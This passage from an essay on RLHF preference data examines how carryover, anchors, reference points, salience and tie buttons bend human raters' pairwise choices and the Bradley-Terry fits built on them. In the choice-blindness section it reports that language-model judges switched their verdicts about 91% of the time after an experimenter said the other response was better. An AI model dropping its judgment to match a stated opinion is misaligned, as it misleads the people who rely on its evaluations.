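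Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos explain the estimates by supposing that people compare coins in memory and value each by how often it wins. If a person compares each pair 40 times and the coins are worth 50, 45 and 18, the settings from one of their simulations give the best coin about 56 wins and the second about 49. If the worst coin is worth 40 instead, it wins more often, and the other two coins' totals fall to about 47 and 40. The gap between them grows slightly, from 6.5 to 7.4. If people compare the two weaker coins less often than the other pairs, the gap can shrink instead, which would account for the differences between individuals.

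Earlier trials with three options can also affect later choices between pairs by limiting what people learn. If people see the reward only for the option they choose, then each time they choose a fairly good third option, they miss a chance to learn about the other two. They may then choose less accurately between those two, even after the third is removed. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest this as a possible explanation for the results of an earlier experiment with monkeys. Raters of AI responses seldom receive such rewards, so this form of learning probably affects their choices less.

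### Whether remembered options belong to the choice set

Carryover can look like a violation of IIA. Simonson and Tversky explain both decoy effects and background contrast by the principle that a trade-off looks better beside a worse one. It may seem arbitrary to say that the worse trade-off violates IIA when it is currently available but not when it is remembered. Some theories make no sharp distinction between the two cases. In *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012), an attribute attracts attention when it is far from its average level in the choice set or, more generally, in an "evoked set". If an evoked set can include remembered options, a pairwise choice can depend on more than two options.

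If remembered options counted as members of the choice set, the hotel result would violate IIA. The odds of choosing the $159 Montreal hotel over the $129 one were 2.0 when the remembered Toronto hotels cost $119 and $269, and 0.62 when they cost $134 and $139. IIA would require equal odds because both sets would contain the same two Montreal hotels.

The main objection to counting remembered options as part of the current choice set is that they can't be chosen. A traveller booking a hotel in Montreal may remember one in Toronto, but can't stay there for the nights in Montreal. Cunningham treats the set on offer and the history of earlier sets as separate influences on choice. It is also hard to know what a rater remembers. It might be the last pair, the last ten, or one striking response from the day before. If analysts could decide this afterwards, they could count any shift in the odds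 as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives or explain it away.

Experiments can also vary availability and memory separately, as the microwave-oven and hotel studies did. In the coin study, remembering a third coin lowered people's estimates of the others, but offering that coin had no measurable effect on how people chose between the better two. Grouping remembered and available options into one set would obscure this difference. Some carryover also involves no remembered option, since a rater may be tired or keep pressing the same key without thinking of any earlier response.

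It therefore seems better to define the choice set as only the options on offer. The opposing argument still matters for prediction, though. If remembered and available options influence people through the same mental process, raters who show strong background contrast are probably more likely to show decoy effects when they see three responses at once. Pairwise data could then provide weak evidence about whether raters would obey IIA in larger sets.

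### What randomising the order achieves

Randomizing the order of trials gives each pair the same chance of following any other, so the effects of earlier comparisons are balanced across pairs on average. Without randomization, a developer might show every comparison of two long answers after a series of short ones, and carryover would look like a preference about length.

Earlier comparisons can still shift the average choice when they are balanced across participants. If half the participants in the hotel study had seen each Toronto pair, about 52% overall would have chosen the better Montreal hotel, compared with 45.6% of those who had seen neither. One Toronto pair had a larger effect than the other, so the two effects do not cancel. A balanced dataset estimates how people choose given that experiment's mix of trials, and a different mix could give a different answer.

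Randomizing the order of comparisons also leaves carryover in individual labels. The two Toronto pairs produced shares 28.5 points apart, so at least 28 people in 100 would choose a different Montreal hotel depending on which Toronto pair they saw first. Averaging reduces the effect if many people judge the same pair after different earlier comparisons. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, which leaves nothing to average within a pair, but a reward model can still average across similar pairs, provided the direction of the carryover is unrelated to the features it learns from.

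Even perfect averaging over histories can distort the fitted scores. Suppose the scores of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, and the Bradley-Terry model holds on every trial except that the history adds or subtracts 1 from the log-odds with equal probability. Averaged over histories, people choose a over b about 69% of the time, b over c 69%, and a over c 84%. These odds are 2.23, 2.23 and 5.32, whereas the scores alone imply 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39. The averages therefore understate the differences in score. They also break the product rule slightly, since the odds of a over b, b over c and c over a multiply to 0.93 instead of one.

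Random order is more useful when the developer records it. Wiener and colleagues arranged their trials so that each duration followed every other equally often, which let them estimate the effect of the previous stimulus on each trial. A developer who stores the rater's identity and the order of trials could compare choices on the same pair when different pairs came before it, and could add the previous choice to the fitted model. Neither is possible if the file contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

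Fatigue needs separate treatment because some pairs are always judged late in a session, whatever the order. Randomising the order within a session spreads tired judgments evenly over the pairs but doesn't improve them. It also can't balance changes over weeks if raters see responses from a newer model only in later batches. A gradual change in the raters' standards would then be mixed up with the difference between the models.

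### Evidence on raters of AI responses

There is little direct evidence that one comparison of AI responses affects the next. The experiments above used products, hazards, sounds and coins, not pairs of written answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress and exposure to distressing material may change which responses raters prefer, and they present a plan for testing this. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and that datasets seldom record what raters saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

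Carryover from earlier comparisons matters when it shifts raters' choices in a consistent direction. Suppose a fifth of labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a soothing answer. The overall probability of preferring it rises by 3 points, and if that probability was 50% before, the fitted difference in scores rises by about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift, whereas random shifts that average zero would fade as the dataset grows.

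Shared working conditions make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among raters of AI responses, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They suggest checking whether preferences drift within a session after accounting for prompt topic, model version and any change in instructions.

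A small check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures how stable such judgments are. Ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of AI responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. (The task allowed "about the same" as an answer, so it was not strictly pairwise.)

This inconsistency could come from carryover, tiredness or changed standards, but randomness alone would be enough to produce it. If a rater has an 80% chance of picking the better response each time, independently, the two choices agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. To detect carryover, a study would have to show the same pair repeatedly while deliberately varying the comparisons before it, as Donkers and colleagues did with hotels.

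The existing experiments suggest that background contrast may be weak when raters move to a new prompt with each trial, as they often do, because this is more like going from a hotel to a car than from one hotel to another. It may be stronger when raters judge several responses to one prompt, two at a time, because what they learn about the trade-off between detail and brevity in one pair applies directly to the next. Response repetition does not depend on similarity between trials, so it could occur in either design.

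## Anchors and reference points

An anchor is a value that a person encounters before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. A reference point is the level against which a person judges an option's features as gains or losses. The two can have opposite effects. Suppose a rater has just seen an answer with a score of 9 out of 10. If the 9 acts as an anchor, the rater will score the next two answers higher. If the rater uses that answer as a reference point, the next two will look worse because they fall short of it. Either way, the rater picks from the same two answers, so the earlier answer may change which one the rater picks, but this cannot violate IIA.

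In a well-known experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, people imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a beer. They would pay more if the friend was going to a resort hotel than to a grocery store, although they would drink the same beer in the same place. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that each location brings a typical price to mind, and that this price acts as an anchor. In one version of their model, a person who values the beer at $10 will pay at most $8 when the remembered price is $8 or less. When the remembered price is between $8 and $12.50, the person will pay up to that price. The limit then stays at $12.50 until the remembered price passes about $44, where the anchor becomes implausible and the limit drops back to $8.

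### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Participants in the beer experiment give a number, whereas raters in a pairwise task only choose the better of two options. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that choice from the difference between the options' scores, so an anchor that raises both scores equally doesn't change the prediction. If a rater would score two answers 6.5 and 6, the model gives the first a 62% chance of winning. That chance is still 62% if an anchor raises the scores to 7.5 and 7. If the rater scored each answer separately, the anchor would raise both recorded scores by a point.

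An anchor that pulls scores towards itself also brings them closer together. If each score moves a quarter of the way towards 9, the scores become 7.125 and 6.75, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375, and the first answer's chance of winning falls to 59%. An anchor of 2 would shrink the gap by the same amount, so only the strength of the pull matters. But if the anchor also shrinks the random part of each judgment by a quarter, the choice probabilities don't change.

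The shift doesn't cancel when the anchor affects only one answer. Suppose both answers would score 6, but the interface shows an earlier rating of 9 beside the first. The anchor pulls the first answer's score a quarter of the way to 9, to 6.75, so that answer now wins 68% of the time.

An anchor also matters if it changes how much weight the rater gives each attribute. For example, a rater might score two answers, A and B, on accuracy and brevity.

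| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The rater favours A when the weight on accuracy is above 0.6 and B when it is below. Earlier trials can move such weights, for example through background contrast. If the rater instead becomes more lenient about accuracy and adds one point to both accuracy scores, the result doesn't change, because both totals rise by the weight on accuracy.

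Many rating interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. An anchor can change this grade without changing the choice. Suppose a rater calls an answer "much better" when it leads by more than 1 point, but an example in the instructions, in which one answer is far better than the other, raises that threshold to 2. For a pair 1.5 points apart, the rater picks the same answer but now calls it "slightly better". This doesn't affect a developer who uses only the choices, but it shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores if the developer uses the grades to set it.

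Choices can be more sensitive to context than numbers. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which context affected choices more than the prices people said they would pay. In one, people considered two macarons now or three in a week. Moving both dates almost a year into the future raised the share preferring three from 43% to 88% among people who chose, but only from 76% to 88% among people who priced each option. The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of prices elsewhere, which weakens the effect of the immediate context. This weakening is probably small for AI responses, which have no familiar market price.

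### Gains and losses from a reference point

In 1991 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a model of reference-dependent choice, in which people value each attribute as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, a pattern called loss aversion. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money.

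With this ratio and a weight of 0.5 on both accuracy and brevity, the rater's preference between A and B depends on the reference point. If the reference point is A, A has a value of zero. B is 2 points worse on accuracy, which counts as −4, and 3 points better on brevity, which counts as +3. B's weighted value is therefore −0.5, and the rater prefers A. If the reference point is B, B has a value of zero. A gains 2 points on accuracy and loses 3 on brevity, which counts as −6. A's weighted value is therefore −2, and the rater prefers B.

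| Reference point (accuracy, brevity) | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3, no better than either answer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 8 and 6, no worse than either answer | −3.0 | −2.0 | 27% |
| 8 and 3, the same as A | 0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| 6 and 6, the same as B | −2.0 | 0 | 12% |

The last column treats the values as Bradley-Terry scores. Moving the reference point doesn't change B's lead while both answers stay above it on every attribute. A reference point of zero on both attributes also gives B a lead of 0.5, because lowering the reference point adds the same amount to both values. If both answers fall below it on every attribute, every difference counts double, so B's lead doubles. The preferred answer can change only if the reference point magnifies the difference on one attribute more than on the other. With a reference point of 9 on accuracy and 2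 on brevity, both answers fall below it on accuracy and above it on brevity. Only the difference in accuracy counts double, so the rater prefers A by 0.5.

Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 students made choices involving a university coffee mug. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would give it up at each of a series of prices. Choosers received nothing and said whether they would rather have a mug or the money at the same prices. Both groups faced the same two outcomes at each price, but the median seller wanted at least $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser preferred the money at $3.12 or more. Sellers were giving up a mug they already had, whereas choosers would only fail to gain one.

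In another study, half of a class of 63 students received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. All later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Among students who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with only 24% of the others. Yet the students with pens had not rated pens as more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly makes an item painful to give up. Unlike an anchor that cancels, the reference point changed the choices, but its effect did not appear in ratings of the separate items.

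Loss aversion also seems to affect ordinary shopping. *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice* adds a reference point to a standard choice model and fits the extended model to supermarket scanner data. The extended model predicted purchases better than the standard one, and its estimates showed significant loss aversion.

People who own nothing still need a standard to judge gains and losses against. Köszegi and Rabin (2002) propose that this reference point is what a person recently expected, rather than what the person has. Raters who are used to accurate, concise answers might then find both A and B disappointing. If everyone always used the same standard, each answer would have one fixed value and the Bradley-Terry model could fit the choices. The scores could still mislead a developer who applied them to people with different expectations.

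### The dispute over loss aversion

The reversal between A and B happens only if losses count more than 1.5 times as much as gains. With a ratio of 1.2, the rater would pick B whichever answer was the reference point. Researchers disagree about whether the ratio is a stable feature of people or depends on the amounts they have recently seen.

In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount and losing another. People appeared loss averse when the possible gains covered a wider range than the losses. Loss aversion disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses had the wider range. Decision by sampling, the theory based on rank, predicts this pattern because someone who has seen many gains above $20 but no losses that large will find a $15 gain modest and a $15 loss severe.

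Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had judged different gambles, so their estimated ratios were not comparable. When they analysed only the gambles that all groups had judged, the pattern disappeared. For example, a person who always wants the possible gain to exceed the possible loss by $5 needs $15 to risk $10, a ratio of 1.5, but $35 to risk $30, a ratio of about 1.17. An analyst who summarises each group with a single ratio could therefore find a difference between groups that follow the same rule but judge different gambles.

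Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett replied that the range of amounts does affect which gambles people accept, and that the estimated ratio is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. The objection seems to refute the claim that loss aversion itself reversed, but the range could still have a weaker effect on choices. There is also a wider dispute about the evidence. *Three Perspectives on Losses* (2021) argues that people can pay more attention to losses than to gains without showing loss aversion in their choices. It also cites Eldad Yechiam's conclusion that Kahneman and Tversky read too much into the early studies they relied on in 1979. This dispute affects the mug and pen experiments less, because they don't depend on ratios estimated from gambles. But those experiments concern possessions, and a rater doesn't own either response.

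### Whether a status quo or a model answer is a third option

A reference point is often something concrete, such as a person's present job or a model answer on the rater's screen. Under the definition of a choice set, it counts as a third option only if the person can pick it. If they can't, the choice is still between two options, and IIA has nothing to constrain.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that their part-time training job is about to end and that they must choose between two new jobs. The old job is a reference point, but they can't keep it, so they have only two options. Kahneman and colleagues use the question to show that people weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages even when they can't keep what they have.

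A status quo can also be one of the two options. In 1990, car owners in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheaper insurance policy that limited their right to sue and a more expensive one that did not. The default was the cheaper policy in New Jersey and the more expensive one in Pennsylvania. Kahneman and colleagues report a study that presented the two schemes to different groups. In the study, 23% of people bought the full right to sue when they had to opt for it, but 53% kept it when it was the default. The odds of choosing it rose from about 0.3 to 1.1. The default changed the reference point (and perhaps the effort of choosing), but the choice set stayed the same.

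The same test applies to whatever a rater sees beside answers A and B.

| What the rater sees | Can the rater pick it? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric describing a good answer | No | Possible reference point |
| A model answer, for comparison only | No | Possible reference point |
| A model answer with its own button | Yes | Third option, and possible reference point |
| A label marking B as the current system's answer | Yes, by picking B | One of two options, and possible reference point |

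A model answer that the rater can see but not pick is the difficult case, because it can act much like a decoy. Suppose it scores 7 on accuracy and 2 on brevity, slightly worse than A on both. With losses counted double and equal weights, A gains 1 point on each attribute and has a value of 1. B loses 1 point on accuracy, which counts as −2, and gains 4 on brevity, so its value is also 1. The rater is therefore indifferent, but B would lead by 0.5 if both answers were above the reference point on both attributes. The model answer thus raises A's share from 38% to 50%.

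The model answer may influence choices through the same mechanism as a decoy, but IIA compares choices from different choice sets, and here the only set is {A, B}. An experimenter could use three groups to separate the effect of seeing the model answer from the effect of being able to choose it. One group would see only A and B, the second would also see the model answer but could not choose it, and the third could choose it. A difference between the first two groups would be an effect of display. A difference in the odds of A over B between the last two would violate IIA, because both groups would see the same screen and only the choice set would differ. The microwave-oven study did not separate these effects.

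### When the rival is the reference

Raters may not need an outside standard, since they can use each response as the standard for judging the other. Pairwise data can't separate the effect of this standard from a response's own value, but several theories make definite predictions about it.

Loss aversion alone makes the rater's choices here more decisive but doesn't change which answers the rater prefers. Suppose the rater judges A against B and B against A, and counts losses double. Every advantage of one answer is a gain for it and a loss for its rival, so each difference counts once as a gain and twice as a loss, and the gap between the answers triples. A's lead with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 grows from 0.5 to 1.5, and B's lead with equal weights also triples.

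#### Joint and separate evaluation

Seeing a rival option can also make an attribute easier to judge. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that 20,000 is more. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the new-looking one ($24 compared with $20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 compared with $19).

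In a 1999 review, Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman call judging options side by side joint evaluation, and judging them one at a time separate evaluation. Preferences can reverse between the two, and their evaluability hypothesis explains this by how hard each attribute is to judge alone. Separate evaluation can even make people prefer less to more. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together.

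Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, offer another explanation for some reversals. People tend to average the merits of a single item but add them up when comparing two. Suppose an answer has a main point worth 9 and a mildly useful extra paragraph worth 5. Someone who sees only this answer averages the two values to 7, so the extra paragraph lowers its rating. Someone who compares it with an answer containing only the main point adds the values and prefers the longer answer, 14 to 9. If raters of AI responses behave this way, pairwise tasks would reward additions that a user reading a single answer would find distracting.

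Either side-by-side or separate evaluation could give the better judgment. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that a dictionary with twice as many entries might usually be worse, because it is heavier and slower to search. A direct comparison can give too much weight to a number that happens to differ. Seeing two AI responses together should help when one exposes an error in the other. It might hurt when one has more headings or examples and the comparison makes the count seem important.

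A reversal between joint and separate evaluation doesn't violate IIA, because people who evaluate a single item aren't choosing between items. But because such reversals occur, scores from pairwise comparisons may not reliably predict how satisfied users will be with answers they see one at a time.

#### Salience

In Bordalo and colleagues' theory, people give extra weight to salient attributes, which are those far from their average level. With only two options, each one changes the average against which the other is compared.

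Their leading example is a choice between two wines. In a shop, the better wine costs $20 and the other $10. A restaurant charges $60 and $50 for them. If the better wine is worth 30 and the other 20, the difference in quality equals the difference in price in both places. In the shop, however, the better wine costs twice as much for only 50% more quality, so price stands out and the buyer picks the cheaper one. In the restaurant, it costs only 20% more, so quality stands out and the buyer picks the better one. The extra $40 on both prices should have cancelled out, but it changed the choice by making the difference in price look smaller. IIA doesn't rule this out, since a wine at $20 and the same wine at $60 are different options.

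The average of A and B is 7 for accuracy and 4.5 for brevity. Bordalo and colleagues measure the salience of an option's attribute by taking the distance between its score and the average, then dividing by the sum of the score and the average. For A this gives 0.07 for accuracy and 0.20 for brevity, and for B it gives 0.08 and 0.14, so brevity is more salient for both. A rater who weights accuracy at 0.7 and brevity at 0.3 would otherwise prefer A. If the rater halves the weight on accuracy because it is less salient, the weights become 0.54 and 0.46 after rescaling, and the rater prefers B. Reducing the accuracy weight by more than about 36% before rescaling is enough to make the rater prefer B.

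#### Pairwise normalisation

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, start from evidence that the brain encodes values relative to one another, because neurons have a limited range of response. In their basic model, an option's value on each attribute is its share of the two options' combined total. With two attributes, the value of x beside y is

x₁/(x₁ + y₁) + x₂/(x₂ + y₂).

A's value is 8/14 + 3/9, or 0.90, and B's is 6/14 + 6/9, or 1.10, so the rater picks B. The two values always sum to 2, so an option wins when its value exceeds 1. Multiplying out the fractions shows that this happens exactly when the product of its attributes is larger than its rival's, so the model favours balanced options. Here, A's product is 24 and B's is 36.

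Weights also cancel out in the basic model. Multiplying both accuracy scores by 0.7 leaves A's share of accuracy at 8/14, so B wins however much the rater cares about accuracy. This seems too rigid for real raters. Landry and Webb acknowledge that the basic model has limited uses and also develop a version with an adjustable parameter.

With three attributes, the basic model can produce cycles. Suppose x scores 3, 2 and 1, y scores 2, 1 and 3, and z scores 1, 3 and 2. All three have the same total, but x beats y by a value of 1.52 to 1.48, and y beats z and z beats x by the same margin. Each winner is better on two of the three attributes. Landry and Webb cite a 1954 experiment by Kenneth May in which 62 people chose between hypothetical spouses, two at a time. Seventeen showed this cycle and nobody showed the opposite one. Such choices contradict the Bradley-Terry model without violating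 IIA.

The theories disagree about a rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7.

| Account | Effect of the rival | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | None | A |
| Loss aversion, each answer judged against the other | Triples the gap when losses count double | A, more decisively |
| Evaluability | Makes hard attributes easier to judge | More support for A if accuracy is hard to judge alone |
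| Salience | Gives brevity extra weight | B, if the discount on accuracy exceeds about 36% |
| Basic pairwise normalisation | Turns scores into shares | B, whatever the weights |

A rater with fixed but equal weights would also pick B, so a single choice of B wouldn't show which account is right. An experimenter could learn more by first using another method to measure how the rater weighs accuracy and brevity, or by adding the same amount to one attribute of both answers. This addition doesn't change the choice with fixed weights, but it can under salience or normalisation.

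### Evidence from AI preference tasks

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that instructions can change which standard people use. Participants saw pairs of short routes through a grid, where a vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. They could judge a route by the points it earned (partial return) or by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions (regret).

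Partial return adds up the points earned on a route, while regret uses the best possible play as a reference point, so the two can rank routes differently. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One route goes three moves towards it and earns −3. The other goes three moves away, picks up a coin and earns −2. The second route has the higher partial return, but it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, so its best final total is −2 − 8 + 50 = 40, compared with 45 for the first route. The second route therefore has a regret of 5, and the first has none.

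When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the relevant quantity for each route, people's choices closely followed the targeted standard. Training people to use a standard also worked well, but in a follow-up it failed for one standard when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some standards and settings. People always chose between the same kind of pair, so the study shows that wording can affect pairwise choices without a third option. It is less clear how much wording matters for chat because, as the researchers note, most feedback on language models concerns a single response, where the differences between these standards largely disappear.

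#### Choice blindness

A person may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their pick, and asked them to explain why it was better. People did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and the 18 reports came from only 11 people.

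One participant chose a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the other response for giving accurate information about the brightness of the "morning star", although that response contained errors. Explanations like this suggest that raters' stated reasons can be a poor guide to why they chose a response.

Each swap came after the person had chosen, when an ordinary rating task would already have recorded the correct label, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The page also showed only one response, without its original position, so people had to recognise the text from memory. Two language models judged the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly reported it. Some explanations still matched the response the person had originally chosen, and 40% of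 participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, so people may have noticed more than they reported.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people would have made the same choice again. Weak preferences would make swaps harder to notice, but so would poor memory or trust in the website. Wu cites earlier work in which people who accepted a swapped choice between faces later tended to prefer the face they believed they had chosen. If the same happens with text, a false report of one choice could shift the next (carryover), but Wu's study did not test this.

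Language models used as judges can be even easier to sway. Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen, then said the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received this version of the prompt, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. All thirteen predate the strongest models of late 2026. The models were still choosing between the same two responses, so the change came from the experimenter's stated opinion.

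#### Preferences that raters construct on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record a prior preference. They distinguish genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable, from preferences that people construct during the task from whatever considerations stand out. Other answers are "non-attitudes", which people give only because the task demands an answer. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys.

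The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish between having no opinion and finding the options nearly equal. Suppose half the raters prefer x over y 90% of the time and the other half have no opinion and pick at random. The overall share for x is 70%, so the fitted difference in scores is 0.85, compared with 2.20 for the first half alone. The fitted scores would be the same if every rater had a mild preference for x and chose it 70% of the time. Raters without an opinion may be the easiest to influence through an anchor or a change of wording, although this is a conjecture.

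Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent answers differed systematically from consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Raters scored single items, so some of the shift could come from differences in how they use the scale, and those differences might cancel in a pairwise choice. Removing raters also discards their preferences along with the noise. If their values differ from everyone else's, the new majority isn't necessarily a better measure of what the original group wanted.

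Their argument is strongest for difficult questions about values. They grant that many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that a constructed preference can be informative. A rater who picks x over y in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a probabilistic model can represent, provided the variation doesn't follow features such as wording or order that a reward model shouldn't learn. Developers can check for this by showing raters the same pair again in a later session, or by asking about it in two equivalent ways.

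## Tasks that look pairwise but show a third option

Whether a task is strictly pairwise depends on what the rater could pick, which a data file may not show. A row with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one may come from a forced choice between two responses, from a screen that also had a "tie" button, or from a ranking of nine responses. An extra option may give IIA content, but only if the rater can pick it rather than just see it.

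### Tie, skip and "both bad" buttons

Visitors to LMArena, a website also known as Chatbot Arena or Arena, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. They can also call a tie or say that neither answer is good enough, so the choice set has four members. If there were only one extra button, t, the choice set would be {x, y, t}, where x and y are the two answers. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking.

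Adding a tie button, t, can change the odds of x over y. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer x, 20 prefer y and 40 have no preference. With the button, x beats y by 40 to 20, so the odds are 2. Without it, the undecided raters must choose x or y. If they pick at random, x wins by about 60 to 40, so the odds are about 1.5. IIA requires the odds to be the same in {x, y} and {x, y, t}, so this change violates it.

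If every trial includes the button, t, then x and y appear together only in {x, y, t}. IIA still constrains choices, because x and t appear together in both {x, y, t} and {x, z, t}.

| Choice set | Share of x | Share of the other response | Share of t | Odds of x over t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, t} | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| {x, z, t}, IIA holds | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| {x, z, t}, IIA fails | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

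The last row is what one might see if z were almost a copy of x, so that most raters could not separate them.

IIA is much more powerful when one option appears in every choice set. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with such a default option, a Luce model fits the choices if and only if IIA holds, provided every option has some chance of being picked. To see why IIA implies a Luce model, let t be the default option, with v(t) = 1, and let v(x) be the odds of x over t. Under IIA, v(x) is the same in every set that contains x. The probabilities in {x, y, t} are therefore in the ratio v(x) : v(y) : 1. Since they add up to one, the probability of x is v(x) / (v(x) + v(y) + 1), which is Luce's formula.

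In a strictly pairwise task, the product rule decides this instead, and three responses must satisfy one equation. Adding a tie button, t, raises the number of equations to three, because each response must have the same odds against t in both of its trials. For ten responses, the tie button raises the number from 36 to 80.

The default must be the same in every trial. Suppose the trials for x and y and for x and z have a tie button, but the trial for y and z has a skip button instead. No other set contains the skip button or both y and z, so IIA doesn't constrain that trial. An analyst would also have to check longer cycles.

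Developers often delete the ties before training, but that doesn't make the task strictly pairwise. If t is a common default and raters obey IIA, the odds of x over y in {x, y, t} are v(x)/v(y), so the remaining choices must satisfy the product rule. If they don't, the raters violated IIA in the original task.

### Whether "tie" is the same option in every trial

One objection is that the tie button t represents a different option in each pair. Pressing it beside x and y means that x and y are about equal, while pressing it beside x and z means that x and z are. An analyst who accepts this objection should label the two options t(x, y) and t(x, z). The sets {x, y, t(x, y)} and {x, z, t(x, z)} then share only x, so IIA is vacuous again.

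The objection seems right for ties. It is weaker for a skip button, because skipping always has the same result, a new pair. For "both bad", the strength of the objection is in between, because that option depends on both responses, but the rater judges them against a standard that need not change from pair to pair.

If a tie is treated as one fixed option, t, Luce's formula also makes the odd prediction that ties become more common as the two responses become less equal, because replacing y with a worse response raises the probabilities of both x and t. It would be reasonable, though, for "both bad" to become more common when one response gets worse.

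Statisticians have built models that avoid this. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) summarises the two classical extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. In the one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater calls a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. The probability that x wins is

v(x) / (v(x) + θv(y)),

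where θ is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. The probability that y wins has the same form, and ties make up the rest. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of x, y and a tie are proportional to

v(x), v(y) and δ√(v(x)v(y)),

where δ sets how common ties are. The table compares the models, with the constants chosen so that two responses of strength 4 tie a third of the time.

| Model | Ties, 4 against 4 | Ties, 4 against 1 | Stronger wins, 4 against 1 | Weaker wins, 4 against 1 | Odds without ties, 4 against 1 |
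|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce, with a tie as one fixed option | 33% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4 |
| Davidson | 33% | 29% | 57% | 14% | 4 |
| Rao and Kupper | 33% | 22% | 67% | 11% | 6 |

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe Davidson's model as compatible with Luce's axiom. This is true once ties are set aside, since the odds between the two responses are then v(x)/v(y), as in the Bradley-Terry model. But if t counts as a single option, Davidson's model violates IIA, because the odds of the response of strength 4 over a tie are 1 against an equal rival and 2 against the weaker one.

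If a developer deletes ties, the Bradley-Terry model fits the remaining choices exactly when Davidson's model is correct, but only approximately when Rao and Kupper's is. For example, under Rao and Kupper's model with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and θ = 2, the odds without ties are 2.5 for the first item over the second, 2.5 for the second over the third, and 6 for the first over the third. Bradley-Terry requires the last figure to be the product of the other two, which is 6.25.

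A developer could instead count each tie as half a win for both responses, as the Elo system does. In the example with 40 undecided raters, deleting the ties gives odds of 2, which describes the raters who have a preference. Counting the ties as half-wins gives 1.5, the odds a forced choice would produce if undecided raters picked at random. Firth and colleagues note that Davidson's model also uses half-wins. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

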